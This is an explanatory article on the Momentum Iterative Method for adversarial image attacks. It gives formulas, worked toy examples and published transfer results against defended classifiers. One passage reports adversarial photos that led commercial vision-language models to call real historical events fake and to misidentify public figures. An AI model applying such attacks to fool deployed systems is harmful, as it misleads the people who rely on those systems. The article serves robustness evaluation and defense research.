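### Why the gradients need normalising

The size of a gradient matters in MIM only because the attack adds gradients together before taking the sign of each component. Without normalisation, a large gradient would outweigh the small ones in the sum.

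The cross-entropy loss is likely to produce gradients of very different sizes across iterations. For a network with two labels, the gradient contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives the true label. If the attack lowers p from 0.99 to 0.01, this factor rises from 0.01 to 0.99. The last gradient could then be 99 times as large as the first, even if the network's scores respond to the pixels in the same way throughout. An unnormalised sum would consist almost entirely of late gradients, and the attack would behave much like I-FGSM. Dong and colleagues normalise the gradients because they noticed such differences.

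"Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum" uses the L1 norm to normalise gradients but describes any distance measure as feasible. Multiplying every normalised gradient by the same positive constant doesn't change the attack, because the signs of the sum stay the same. The Torchattacks library therefore produces the same attack when it divides by the mean absolute value instead of the sum, which multiplies every entry by the number of coordinates. Switching to the L2 norm could change some signs, because it gives less weight to gradients concentrated in a few coordinates.

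The division fails if the gradient is exactly zero. This can happen when a network is so confident that the computer rounds the true label's probability to 1. I-FGSM leaves the image unchanged in this case, because the sign of zero is zero, but MIM divides zero by zero. The adversarial-attacks-pytorch code doesn't guard against this at the division, and an undefined value would make every later sum for that image undefined too. Adding a tiny constant to the denominator avoids the error, but the attack can still get stuck. Late in a run, the old sum still moves the image, but at the first step there is no old sum, so the image doesn't change and the next gradient is zero again. A tester who doesn't check for this may count the image as one the defense protected.

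### Three steps by hand

Suppose an image has two coordinates, (100, 150), and the attack has a budget of ε = 6 and takes T = 3 steps, so α = 2. Suppose also that the loss gets steeper as the attack proceeds and that its slope in the second coordinate changes sign before the last step.

| Step | Gradient | Normalised gradient | Sum for μ = 1 | Move for μ = 0 | Move for μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
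| 1 | (0.003, 0.001) | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.75, 0.25) | (+2, +2) | (+2, +2) |
| 2 | (0.016, 0.004) | (0.80, 0.20) | (1.55, 0.45) | (+2, +2) | (+2, +2) |
| 3 | (0.070, −0.030) | (0.70, −0.30) | (2.25, 0.15) | (+2, −2) | (+2, +2) |

The two runs visit the same points until the last move, so they use the same gradients. The attack ends at (106, 152) with μ = 0 and at (106, 156) with μ = 1. With μ = 1, the first two gradients contribute 0.45 to the sum in the second coordinate, and the third gradient, which has the opposite sign, is too small to reverse it.

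Without normalisation, the second entry of the final sum would be 0.001 + 0.004 − 0.030 = −0.025. The last gradient would determine the sign, so momentum would make no difference. A low enough μ has a similar effect. With μ = 0.7, the normalised entry is about −0.04 and the coordinate reverses direction, while with μ = 0.8 it is 0.02 and the coordinate keeps moving the same way.

Momentum makes the third step less effective if the loss is roughly linear around the current point. Following the sign of the current gradient, (+2, −2), would raise the loss by 2 × 0.070 + 2 × 0.030 = 0.20, while the momentum step, (+2, +2), raises it by only 0.08. The sign of the current gradient always gives the best step on a linear loss, so momentum can't improve on it there. Momentum helps when the current gradient is a poor guide to where the attack should end up, for instance because the slope has reversed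 in a small dip.

### Step size and the edge of the budget

The original MIM takes T steps of size ε/T, so it can't leave the box. It needs no projection, only the usual clipping to valid pixel values.

The drawback of using a step size of ε/T is that a coordinate reaches the edge of the box only if all T steps have the same sign. In a ten-step attack with ε = 16, each step is 1.6, so one step in the opposite direction leaves the coordinate 12.8 from its original value, and five steps in each direction return it to that value. Because momentum makes the signs change less often, it also tends to produce larger total changes than I-FGSM with the same budget.

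Many versions include a projection. Dong and colleagues put one in the formula on their conference poster, though it has no effect when the step size is ε/T. Software often uses larger steps, which make the projection essential. The defaults in thu-ml's *Source code for ares.attack.mim*, part of the ARES library, are ε = 4/255, a step of 1/255 and 20 steps, so without projection a coordinate could move five times ε. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) uses μ = 1 and ten steps of 2/255 for ImageNet with ε = 16/255. The steps add up to 20/255, so a coordinate can take one step in the opposite direction and still reach 16/255.

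Larger steps have a side effect in MIM that they don't have in I-FGSM, because projection changes the image but not the accumulated sum of gradients. If a coordinate stays at the edge of its allowed range for ten steps while the gradient keeps pointing outwards, the sum keeps growing. With μ = 1, the gradient may then have to point inwards for many steps before the coordinate moves back. Two attacks called MIM can therefore behave quite differently depending on their step size, so an evaluation should state it along with ε, T and μ.

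In *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, Zhang, Yao and Wang (2024) varied the step size from 0.8 to 1.2 times ε/T. Larger steps improved transfer for several momentum attacks, although too large a step could reduce it. Part of the gain may arise because no coordinate can use more than 80% of the budget when the step size is 0.8 times ε/T.

### Results from a single network

Dong and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet validation images that all seven of their networks classified correctly. Four of the networks had ordinary training, and three had ensemble adversarial training. They set ε = 16 on the 0–255 scale, with ten steps and μ = 1. The table shows how often each target network misclassified examples computed on Inception v3. The first column gives white-box results, because Inception v3 is also the target, and the other columns give transfer results.

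| Attack | Inception v3 | Inception v4 | Inception ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 | Inception ResNet v2, ensemble-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% | 4.8% |
| I-FGSM | 100.0% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% | 4.1% |
| MIM | 100.0% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% | 7.8% |

Nearly all the benefit of momentum is in transfer to other networks. On Inception v4, MIM more than doubled the success rate of I-FGSM. Dong and colleagues repeated the experiment with each of the other three ordinary networks as the source, giving 24 pairs of source and target in total. MIM transferred better than both FGSM and I-FGSM in all 24, and its success rate was more than twice that of I-FGSM in 20. FGSM transferred better than I-FGSM in 22 of the 24, all except the attacks on Inception v3 from Inception v4 and from Inception ResNet v2. With any single network as the source, even MIM fooled the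 ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 on fewer than 16% of images.

The white-box results provide very little evidence about which iterative attack is stronger, because both succeeded on nearly every image. Across the four sources, I-FGSM's success rate was 98.6% to 100% and MIM's was 98.5% to 100%. The 2017 version of the paper also tested attacks that had to fool eight networks at once, which left a little more room for a difference. With 4 to 20 steps, the two attacks' success rates on any one network differed by at most 1.1 percentage points. Some of those networks were adversarially trained, but I-FGSM still fooled them on nearly every image when it had their gradients. These experiments therefore can't show whether momentum helps a white-box attack on a network that I-FGSM often fails to fool.

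Later groups have reproduced the gain in transfer. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer*, reran the Inception v3 experiment with 1,000 images of their own. Zhang and colleagues used 10,000 images and computed the attacks on VGG-16, an older convolutional network. Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, computed the attacks on ResNet-50, and their targets included ViT-B/16, a transformer that processes an image as a grid of patches. All figures below use ε = 16 and ten steps.

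| Experiment | Source | Target | I-FGSM | MIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Inception v3 | Inception v4 | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| Yin and colleagues | Inception v3 | Inception v4 | 27.5% | 54.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | VGG-16 | average of several networks | 36.1% | 55.6% |
| Tao and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 | 18.5% | 36.3% |
| Tao and colleagues | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | 6.8% | 12.5% |

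The success rates vary a lot with the pair of networks, but MIM succeeds 1.5 to 2.2 times as often as I-FGSM in every row.

### Choosing μ

Dong and colleagues chose μ by trying values from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, with Inception v3 as the source model. The attack's success on each of three other networks rose until μ was about 1 and then fell. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with several momentum attacks and found 1.0 or 1.2 best.

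The weights explain the shape of the curve. Near μ = 0, MIM behaves like I-FGSM. At μ = 2, the first gradient outweighs all the later ones combined, so the attack moves closer to FGSM with its single step split into smaller steps. Both of these attacks transfer worse than MIM at μ = 1.

The default μ of 1 was chosen for how well the attack transfers, so it may not be the best value for a white-box attack. A tester with access to the target's gradients could try several values on the target itself.

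### More steps can hurt transfer

More steps usually help or do no harm on the source network, but they can reduce transfer to other networks. When Dong and colleagues increased the number of steps from 1 to 10, I-FGSM's success on other networks gradually fell, while MIM's stayed high. They concluded that I-FGSM overfits its source network and that momentum reduces this overfitting.

When adversarial examples are made on a single source network, momentum seems to slow the decline in success at higher step counts without preventing it. Yin and colleagues went up to 20 steps, and success on Inception v4 declined for MIM as well. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, I-FGSM's success rate fell from 37.1% with 2 steps to 15.5% with 20, and MIM's fell more slowly. The 2017 version of Dong and colleagues' paper reported the opposite trend for MIM, with success on VGG-16 rising from 74.0% with 4 steps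 to 77.9% with 20, but those examples were made by attacking eight networks at once. Zhang and colleagues point out that ten steps became the usual setting because later work copied it from Dong and colleagues. It isn't the best number for every attack.

Tao and colleagues blame the sign step for the decline. As the attack approaches a maximum, the gradient shrinks but the sign step doesn't, so the attack may overshoot or move back and forth. They replaced the sign with a rule that only lets the effective step in each coordinate shrink, and transfer from ResNet-50 to Inception v3 rose from 36.3% to 41.3%. Zhang and colleagues also improved MIM by taking large steps first and small ones later. Their exponential schedule uses about 63% of the budget on the first step and raised average transfer from 55.6% to 59.9%.

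Overshooting is probably not the whole explanation. With α = ε/T, a 20-step attack takes steps a tenth as large as a 2-step attack, so it should overshoot less. Success falls on other networks, but I-FGSM still fools ResNet-50, the source network, on 99.7% of images after ten steps. This fits overfitting to the source at least as well as it fits a failure to climb the loss.

### Are the directions really steadier?

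To check that momentum works as intended, Dong and colleagues attacked Inception v3 with 1,000 images and measured the average cosine similarity between successive perturbations. The similarity was higher for MIM than for I-FGSM, so MIM's direction changed less from one step to the next.

This result confirms the mechanism, but it was inevitable. With μ = 1, the ninth and tenth sums share nine gradients. Even if all ten gradients were perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between these two sums would be 0.95, while the cosine between I-FGSM's successive gradients would be 0. MIM's steps use only the signs of the sums, so they would be somewhat less similar. High similarity therefore shows that MIM changes direction slowly, not that it has found a better direction.

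Dong and colleagues mention that steadier directions also make the total change larger in the L2 norm (the ordinary straight-line distance), which may account for some of the transfer. In the three-step example, I-FGSM moved the image by (6, 2), a distance of 6.3, and MIM moved it by (6, 6), a distance of 8.5. Both changes are within the same L∞ budget.

They also varied the budget from 1 to 40, with a fixed step size of 1. White-box success quickly reached 100% for both iterative attacks, but FGSM became less successful at large budgets, where its linear assumption is least accurate. On ResNet-152, transfer success rose roughly in proportion to the budget for all three attacks, and fastest for MIM. An attacker using MIM can therefore reach a given transfer rate with a less visible change.

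### L2 and targeted versions

For a budget on the L2 distance, the attack computes the same sum but steps along the sum itself, scaled to unit length, instead of along its signs:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\,\frac{g_{t+1}}{\|g_{t+1}\|_2}$$

Coordinates with large entries now move farther than those with small ones. With α = ε/T, the path again stays within the budget.

Under the L2 limit, adversarial examples computed on Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 on 67.6% of images with momentum and 39.9% without it. Both rates are well above their L∞ counterparts, but they don't show that L2 attacks transfer better, because the L2 limit was looser. Dong and colleagues allowed an L2 distance of 16√N for an image with N coordinates, which is the distance from the centre of the L∞ box to its corners. The L2 attack could therefore use every image available to the L∞ attack, and many more.

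Like Step-LL, the targeted version of MIM moves against the gradient of the loss for a chosen wrong label, y*:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x_t,y^*)}{\|\nabla_x L(x_t,y^*)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

The formula in Dong and colleagues' paper omits the first gradient symbol, ∇, so its numerator is just the loss. This is a misprint, and implementing it literally would produce a useless attack. The loss is a single positive number, so adding it to every coordinate would make the whole sum positive, and each step would shift every pixel value by the same amount in the same direction. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), a report on the 2017 contest in which MIM won both attack tracks, prints the targeted version with the gradient in the numerator, but divides by the gradient's standard deviation instead of its L1 norm.

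## Why do momentum attacks transfer to other models, and what does that test?

A transfer attack doesn't use the target's gradients, so a defense can't stop it by making those gradients useless. MIM transfers well to other networks, so it is useful for testing defenses as well as for attacking them.

Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, contrast neural network defenses with cryptography, where a system that withstands a fully informed attacker also withstands a less informed one. In principle, the same is true of neural networks, because an attacker with full access could ignore the gradients and run the transfer attack too. But a defense can pass white-box tests and still fail against a transfer attack, because white-box tests often consist only of gradient attacks. Tramèr and colleagues therefore advise researchers to test every defense with both white-box and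 transfer attacks.

### A defense built to withstand transfer

Tramèr and colleagues designed ensemble adversarial training to stop a network from lowering its training loss by weakening the attack. The Step-LL examples in each batch come either from the network being trained or from one of a few pre-trained networks, chosen at random. The pre-trained networks' parameters are fixed, so training can't weaken the examples generated from them.

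This reduced the masking. On Inception v3, a single step had produced 7% of the iterative attack's loss. That rose to 13% with two fixed networks and 18% with three, almost as high as without any adversarial training.

For the transfer test, Tramèr and colleagues computed adversarial examples on three networks they had not used in training, first on each network separately and then on all three together. They used five methods (Step-LL, R+Step-LL, FGSM, I-FGSM and PGD) with ε = 16, which gave 20 attacks in all. The table shows error rates.

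| Network and source of its training examples | Clean images | White-box Step-LL | Strongest transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, itself only | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, itself and two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, itself and three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, itself only | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, itself and two fixed networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

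The best network's error under the strongest transfer attack was 27.0%, only 6.8 points above its error on clean images. FGSM examples transferred best, and attacking all three surrogates at once was no more effective than attacking them one at a time. The last column gives the highest error from any single attack. The error would be the same or higher if it counted every image that at least one of the 20 attacks broke. The networks remained vulnerable to white-box attacks that used R+Step-LL or took several steps.

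Tramèr and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to expect some robustness to new transfer attacks. If 𝒜_train stands for the attacks used in training and 𝒜* for a new one, then with high probability

$$R(\mathcal{A}^*) \le \hat R(\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}) + \mathrm{disc}(\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}, \mathcal{A}^*) + \text{terms that shrink with more training data}$$

Here R is the expected loss under the new attack and R̂ is the average loss in training. The discrepancy, disc, measures how differently a pair of networks can behave under the old and new attacks. For each training attack, it is the largest difference, over all pairs of networks, between how often the two agree on that attack's examples and how often they agree on the new attack's examples. These values are then averaged over the training attacks. Nobody can know the discrepancy for an attack that doesn't exist yet, so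 the bound only helps if future attacks resemble the old ones. Tramèr and colleagues did not test MIM.

### The 2017 competition

The machine learning conference NIPS held a contest in 2017 that scored each defense by its average accuracy over all submitted attacks. Tramèr and colleagues' Inception ResNet v2 ranked first among 70 entries in the first development round with 95.3%, and the runner-up scored 89.9%. The organisers had chosen easy images, and the network's accuracy without any attack was 97.9%.

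Tramèr and colleagues then released the network, and most of the final defenses were built on it. Dong and colleagues won the untargeted attack track by running MIM on eight networks at once, including the released network and the two Inception v3 networks from the same project. Their entry was therefore partly a white-box attack against any defense built on the released network, so their win is weaker evidence of transfer to unknown networks than it first appears.

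A defense can also have a high average score and still do badly against some attacks. The winning defense, which removed noise from images before classifying them, averaged 95.3% but scored as low as 11.8% against some attacks. An entry that randomly perturbed images and passed them to the released network had the highest worst-case score, 53.6%.

### Attacking several surrogates at once

Dong and colleagues merge surrogates by averaging their logits, the scores a network gives to the labels before it turns them into probabilities. For K networks with weights w_k that sum to 1,

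$$l(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, l_k(x)$$

The attack then treats l(x) as the output of one large network. Dong and colleagues compared fusing the logits with averaging the probabilities or the losses. They attacked three ordinary networks with each method and tested the examples on a fourth. With MIM, fused logits fooled the fourth network on 69.6% to 87.9% of images, averaged probabilities on 67.0% to 83.3%, and averaged losses on 65.2% to 81.9%.

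A two-label example suggests why. Suppose the true label's logit is 4 higher than the wrong label's in one network and 2 lower in a second, so the second network is already fooled. Averaging the losses gives the second network's scores 49 times as much influence on the gradient as the first's, and averaging the probabilities gives them about 6 times as much. In both cases, the attack works mostly on a network that already gives the wrong answer. Fusing the logits gives the two networks' scores equal influence.

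Using three surrogates instead of one helped I-FGSM about as much as adding momentum did. I-FGSM's success rate on Inception v4 was 22.8% with the best single surrogate and 61.0% with three. MIM's success rate was 62.1% with its best single surrogate and 81.2% with three.

Dong and colleagues then added Tramèr and colleagues' three ensemble-trained networks, holding out one of these at a time and attacking the other six networks. The first figure in each cell below is the success rate from the best single ordinary surrogate with up to ten steps. The second is the rate from six surrogates, against which the two iterative attacks took 20 steps.

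| Held-out network | FGSM | I-FGSM | MIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, two fixed networks | 14.6% → 15.4% | 9.3% → 18.6% | 26.1% → 37.6% |
| Inception v3, three fixed networks | 13.2% → 15.0% | 8.9% → 18.7% | 21.7% → 40.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, two fixed networks | 7.5% → 6.4% | 6.2% → 9.9% | 15.7% → 23.3% |

Adding surrogates barely helped FGSM and slightly weakened it on the Inception ResNet v2. This probably explains why Tramèr and colleagues, whose strongest transfer attack was FGSM, saw no benefit from attacking several networks. The iterative attacks gained more from the added surrogates, and MIM fooled each defended network at least twice as often as I-FGSM did.

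The 27.0% and 23.3% for the Inception ResNet v2 aren't directly comparable because Tramèr and colleagues' error rate includes images that the network got wrong without an attack, whereas Dong and colleagues used only images that all seven networks classified correctly. If the images misclassified without an attack stay wrong under attack, Tramèr and colleagues' strongest attack fooled the network on about 8.5% of the images it had classified correctly. The corresponding figures for the two Inception v3 networks are 13.6% and 12.1%. All three are close to Dong and colleagues' FGSM results from single surrogates (7.5%, 14.6% and 13.2%), so the choice of images probably made little difference. On this scale, MIM with six surrogates was roughly three times as successful as Tramèr and colleagues' strongest attack.

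A more serious caveat is that, for every target, two of the six surrogates had been trained with the same defense. An attacker who knows nothing about the target wouldn't necessarily have such networks. One such network may not be enough on its own, since Tramèr and colleagues found that examples from one of their defended Inception v3 networks did not fool the other. But Dong and colleagues didn't repeat their experiment without those two surrogates.

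A later experiment suggests that the surrogates don't need to include related defended models. In *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) used three undefended networks together to attack the defended Inception ResNet v2 with ε = 8, half the earlier budget. I-FGSM fooled it on 13.6% of images, MIM on 31.7% and the strongest newer attack on 67.5%. These percentages aren't comparable with those of Dong and colleagues because the later experiment used smaller images and a different sample. Still, the network had seemed nearly immune to transfer in 2017, and it turned out to be vulnerable to attacks made on undefended surrogates.

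### Why might momentum help?

In Dong and colleagues' main explanation, examples transfer because trained networks have similar boundaries between labels, but each network also has small regions near an image where it alone makes a mistake. I-FGSM may settle in one of these regions, while MIM's steadier direction may carry it past them. Their measurements confirm that MIM's direction is steadier, but they did not check whether I-FGSM's examples really lie in such regions.

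Some indirect support comes from an attack called RAP, which looks for wide regions of high loss instead of narrow peaks. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) computed examples on ResNet-50 and tested them on Inception v3. RAP succeeded on 63.0% of images and MIM on 37.4%. Examples from wide regions therefore seem to transfer well, but this doesn't show that momentum finds such regions.

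Dong and colleagues also suggest that MIM's examples transfer better because they are larger in the L2 norm. Size may explain much of the gain on some networks but little on others. If it were all that mattered, FGSM would transfer best, because it moves nearly every coordinate by the full ε. In Wang and colleagues' tests on VGG-16, FGSM reached 54.6%, close to MIM's 57.9% and well above I-FGSM's 36.5%. On PiT, a transformer, FGSM reached only 14.1%, much nearer to I-FGSM's 11.7% than to MIM's 22.5%.

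Tao, Long and colleagues measured the visible change with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares a network's features on the original and altered images. It was 11.7 for I-FGSM and 30.3 for MIM at the same ε, so momentum alters images more. But a bigger change doesn't always transfer better. PGN, a newer attack, transferred better than RAP to every other network in the comparison, although its distance was 56.4 and RAP's was 68.0. A proper test would compare I-FGSM and MIM examples of equal L2 size, which these experiments didn't do.

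Dong and colleagues compare making an adversarial example to training a network. The surrogates correspond to training data, and success on other networks to accuracy on new data. Momentum often helps trained networks generalise, so perhaps it does the same for adversarial examples. The analogy correctly predicts that more surrogates improve transfer. It also fits the findings that I-FGSM transfers less well with more steps, which resembles overfitting, and that long MIM runs work better when the attack uses many surrogates. However, it doesn't explain what momentum changes about the example.

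The decline with more steps also complicates the usual comparison between the two attacks. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, I-FGSM did slightly better with two steps (37.1%) than MIM did with ten (36.3%). MIM may also do better with a different number of steps, but much of its lead at ten steps comes from I-FGSM transferring worse with ten steps than with two.

### Does it matter that MIM may not converge?

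Tao, Long and colleagues argue that attacks based on the sign of a gradient may not converge, even on simple problems with a single peak. Suppose the loss depends on one pixel and peaks when its value is 101, the search starts at 100, and each step is 2. I-FGSM alternates between 102 and 100 indefinitely. MIM with μ = 1 also alternates between them, but it stays in place for one step after each move because the new gradient cancels the accumulated sum.

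Their alternative, AdaMI, keeps MIM's sum g but replaces its sign with a scaled version. For each coordinate i, it updates a running average of the squared sums and uses it to set the step:

$$v_{t+1,i} = \beta\, v_{t,i} + (1-\beta)\, g_{t+1,i}^2$$

$$x_{t+1,i} = \Pi\left(x_{t,i} + \alpha_t\, \frac{g_{t+1,i}}{\sqrt{v_{t+1,i} + \delta}}\right)$$

The tiny constant δ prevents division by zero. With β = 0, the fraction is almost exactly the sign of g, as in MIM. With a larger β, earlier values also affect the step length. In the theoretical version, α_t shrinks in proportion to 1/√t.

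Tao, Long and colleagues prove that the loss at the average of the points AdaMI visits approaches its maximum if the loss is concave, meaning that it never dips between two points. They defend this assumption on the grounds that the box is small. But Mądry and colleagues found many separate maxima in such boxes, with lower loss between them, which a concave function can't have. The proof also concerns the average of the points, whereas the attack returns the last one. And a higher loss on the surrogate doesn't guarantee better transfer.

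In experiments by Tao, Long and colleagues, AdaMI transferred slightly better than MIM. With ResNet-34 as the surrogate, its success rate was 0.4 to 4.3 percentage points higher on all seven other networks in the main comparison. They chose β by a search that took transfer into account, which may have contributed to the gain. Their tables give two different success rates for AdaMI on the same small transformer, 19.1% and 18.4%, so differences of less than a point mean little.

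Their results also allow a rough comparison between convergence and momentum. AdaGrad, which has a convergence guarantee for concave losses but no momentum, raised I-FGSM's success rate on Inception v3 from 20.6% to 21.4%. MIM, which uses momentum but has no such guarantee, reached 36.8%. Failure to converge therefore seems to be a minor part of the transfer problem.

### Where does plain MIM stand now?

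MIM is no longer one of the strongest transfer attacks. Wang and colleagues compared many published attacks in a common setup, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, 1,000 images, ε = 16 and ten steps for iterative attacks. The published averages include success on ResNet-50 itself, which makes the iterative attacks look better at transfer than they are. The last column below therefore averages only the seven other ordinary networks and the five defenses.

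| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | Average without ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 28.7% |
| I-FGSM | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 21.7% |
| MIM | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 33.1% |
| VMI-FGSM | 70.8% | 57.3% | 31.9% | 48.8% |
| GRA | 84.6% | 81.9% | 46.3% | 65.4% |

VMI-FGSM and GRA both build on MIM and also use gradients from points near the current image. GRA succeeds about twice as often as MIM on average. But three later attacks, I-FGS²M, AI-FGTM and VA-I-FGSM, had lower average success rates than MIM in this benchmark.

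Attacks that run the same number of steps can take different amounts of computation. Tao, Long and colleagues measured 20.9 seconds for ten steps of MIM and 288.4 seconds for ten steps of NCS, one of the strongest newer attacks. A tester with little computing time may still have reason to run MIM first.

Newer attacks still commonly use momentum. Wang and colleagues use MIM as the default base for several types of attack, including those that alter the image before computing the gradient and those that use multiple surrogates. Tao, Long and colleagues added momentum to four of the image-altering attacks, and the attacks' success rates on Inception v3 rose by 11 to 25 percentage points.

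Transfer attacks on vision-language models, which answer questions about images, often use PGD instead of momentum. Tao and colleagues list several such attacks that combine images and text in increasingly complex ways but still compute the change with PGD. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used plain PGD in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* to show how much a basic attack can do. Their surrogates were public CLIP models, which represent images and text in a shared space.

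The altered images fooled commercial systems that the researchers had no direct access to. The researchers changed photographs of eight well-documented historical events to try to get models to call the events fake. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 37.5% of trials and Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview in all of them. In a test with photographs of public figures, four models failed to identify the right person in 84% to 96% of cases and named the person the researchers had chosen in 22% to 54%.

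These attacks still transferred after thousands of steps, which fits the idea that using several surrogates and varied views of an image reduces overfitting. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues showed that momentum isn't necessary for transfer in this setting, but they did not compare PGD with MIM, so we can't tell whether momentum would help.

### When a transfer attack fails

A failed transfer attack may only mean that the surrogate was a poor match for the target. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, MIM examples from ResNet-50 fooled an undefended vision transformer (ViT) on only 14.5% of images. If the ViT were mistaken for a defended network, this result could be misread as 85.5% robust accuracy.

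A low success rate for MIM can reflect the limits of MIM as well as those of the surrogate. Wang and colleagues also tested the High-level Guided Denoiser, which had lost all its accuracy in Uesato and colleagues' re-test. MIM fooled it on 17.9% of images, while GRA, with the same surrogate and budget, fooled it on 73.6%.

Errors on clean images can inflate an attack's success rate. In the same benchmark, FGSM, I-FGSM and MIM had success rates of 40.0%, 39.7% and 40.6% against an adversarially trained network. Wang and colleagues count every wrong label as a success, including on images that the network would have misclassified without an attack. The three rates are so similar that these ordinary mistakes probably account for most of the successes.

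Mahmood and colleagues use an undefended network as a control. They run the same attack on it and subtract its accuracy from the defended network's. If the undefended network keeps 85% accuracy and the defended one 88%, they credit the defense with three percentage points. If the undefended network keeps 99%, the attack is too weak to test the defense.

They also bring the surrogate closer to the target by training it on labels the target produces. They tested nine defenses against six attacks, including MIM, on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale images of clothing. Seven of the nine defenses improved accuracy by less than 25 percentage points over an undefended network.

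## How do the attacks differ from PGD on the same input?

FGSM, R+FGSM, I-FGSM, MIM and PGD all search the same box and choose directions by the sign of a gradient or a sum of gradients. The table below gives each attack in its usual form, where T is the number of steps. All five also clip the result to valid pixel values.

| Attack | Starting point | Gradients | Step size | Projection onto the box | Memory of past gradients | Restarts |
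|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | original image | 1 | ε | not needed | none | pointless |
| R+FGSM | random corner of the box with half-width α | 1 | ε − α | not needed | none | possible, but the original uses one draw |
| I-FGSM | original image | T | ε/T or a fixed value | only if T steps can exceed ε | none | pointless |
| MIM | original image | T | ε/T | only if T steps can exceed ε | sum of all normalised gradients | pointless |
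| PGD | uniformly random point in the full box | T per run | a fixed value, often ε/4 | needed | none | usually several |

FGSM, I-FGSM and MIM contain no randomness, so restarts are pointless. A second run repeats the first exactly unless the network itself is random.

R+FGSM starts from a random corner and PGD from a random point, at similar Euclidean distances from the original image. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 coordinates, a typical PGD start is about 32ε away, and an R+FGSM start with α = ε/2 is 27.7ε away.

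The step size also determines whether a tester can extend a run. Tao, Long and colleagues point out that I-FGSM and MIM with steps of ε/T need the number of steps, T, in advance, so a tester can't continue a ten-step run to see what twenty steps would do. The twenty-step attack takes smaller steps from the beginning and covers the same total distance. PGD's step size doesn't depend on T, so extra steps extend the search.

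### Two losses, five attacks

Two invented losses for a single pixel show what these differences can do. Let x be the change to the pixel and let the budget be 1, so x can lie anywhere from −1 to 1. Both losses are 0 at the original value, x = 0, and consist of three straight pieces with these slopes:

| | First piece | Second piece | Third piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss A | +1 below −0.15 | −1 from −0.15 to 0.15 | +3 above 0.15 |
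| Loss B | +1 below 0.35 | −1 from 0.35 to 0.55 | +3 above 0.55 |

An attack succeeds if it ends where the loss is above 1. Loss A is above 1 when x is greater than about 0.53, and loss B when x is greater than about 0.83. Both losses are highest at x = 1, where A is 2.40 and B is 1.50. Adversarial examples therefore exist for both losses, so an attack that fails has missed them.

I-FGSM and MIM both take ten steps of 0.1. MIM uses μ = 1 and does not move when its accumulated gradient is zero. R+FGSM uses α = 0.5. PGD starts from a uniformly random point and takes ten steps of 0.25.

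| Attack | Path on A | Final loss on A | Path on B | Final loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0 → −1 | −0.70 | 0 → 1 | 1.50 |
| I-FGSM | 0, −0.1, −0.2, −0.1, −0.2, … | 0.10 | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.3, 0.4, … | 0.30 |
| MIM | 0, −0.1, −0.2, −0.3, −0.3, −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0, −0.1, −0.2 | 0.10 | 0, 0.1, 0.2, … , 0.9, 1 | 1.50 |
| R+FGSM, upward draw | 0.5 → 1 | 2.40 | 0.5 → 0 | 0 |
| R+FGSM, downward draw | −0.5 → 0 | 0 | −0.5 → 0 | 0 |
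| PGD from −0.6 | −0.6, −0.35, −0.1, −0.35, −0.1, … | 0.10 | −0.6, −0.35, −0.1, 0.15, 0.4, 0.15, 0.4, … | 0.30 |
| PGD from 0.6 | 0.6, 0.85, 1, 1, … | 2.40 | 0.6, 0.85, 1, 1, … | 1.50 |

On loss A, the original pixel value lies inside the dip, where the slope points away from the adversarial examples. FGSM follows the slope to the wrong end of the box, and I-FGSM gets stuck at the small peak at −0.15. MIM overshoots that peak and turns round. After eight steps it is back at 0 with an accumulated gradient of zero, as it started, so it would repeat this loop forever. R+FGSM succeeds on the half of its random draws that jump upwards over the edge of the dip.

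On loss B, the slope at the original value points in the right direction, and the dip comes later. FGSM computes its gradient once and steps over the dip. I-FGSM gets stuck at the peak at 0.35. MIM has taken four upward steps when it reaches the dip, so its sum is 4. The two downward slopes in the dip only reduce the sum to 2, so MIM keeps moving up. A dip that reached past 0.7 would have stopped it, and so would a smaller μ. With μ = 0.7, it turns back at 0.5. R+FGSM always fails, because an upward random step lands inside the dip and a downward one leaves too little budget to get past it.

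Momentum finds the adversarial examples on B but misses those on A. The random step of R+FGSM can find the ones on A but misses those on B, so neither attack is simply a stronger version of the other. FGSM even outperforms I-FGSM on B, although I-FGSM uses more computation.

### What the random start contributes

One run of PGD on loss A succeeds if it starts above 0.15, where the slope is +3. From any other start, it loops around the small peak, because a step of 0.25 can't cross a dip that is 0.3 wide. The starts above 0.15 cover 0.85 of a range of length 2, so the probability of success is 0.425.

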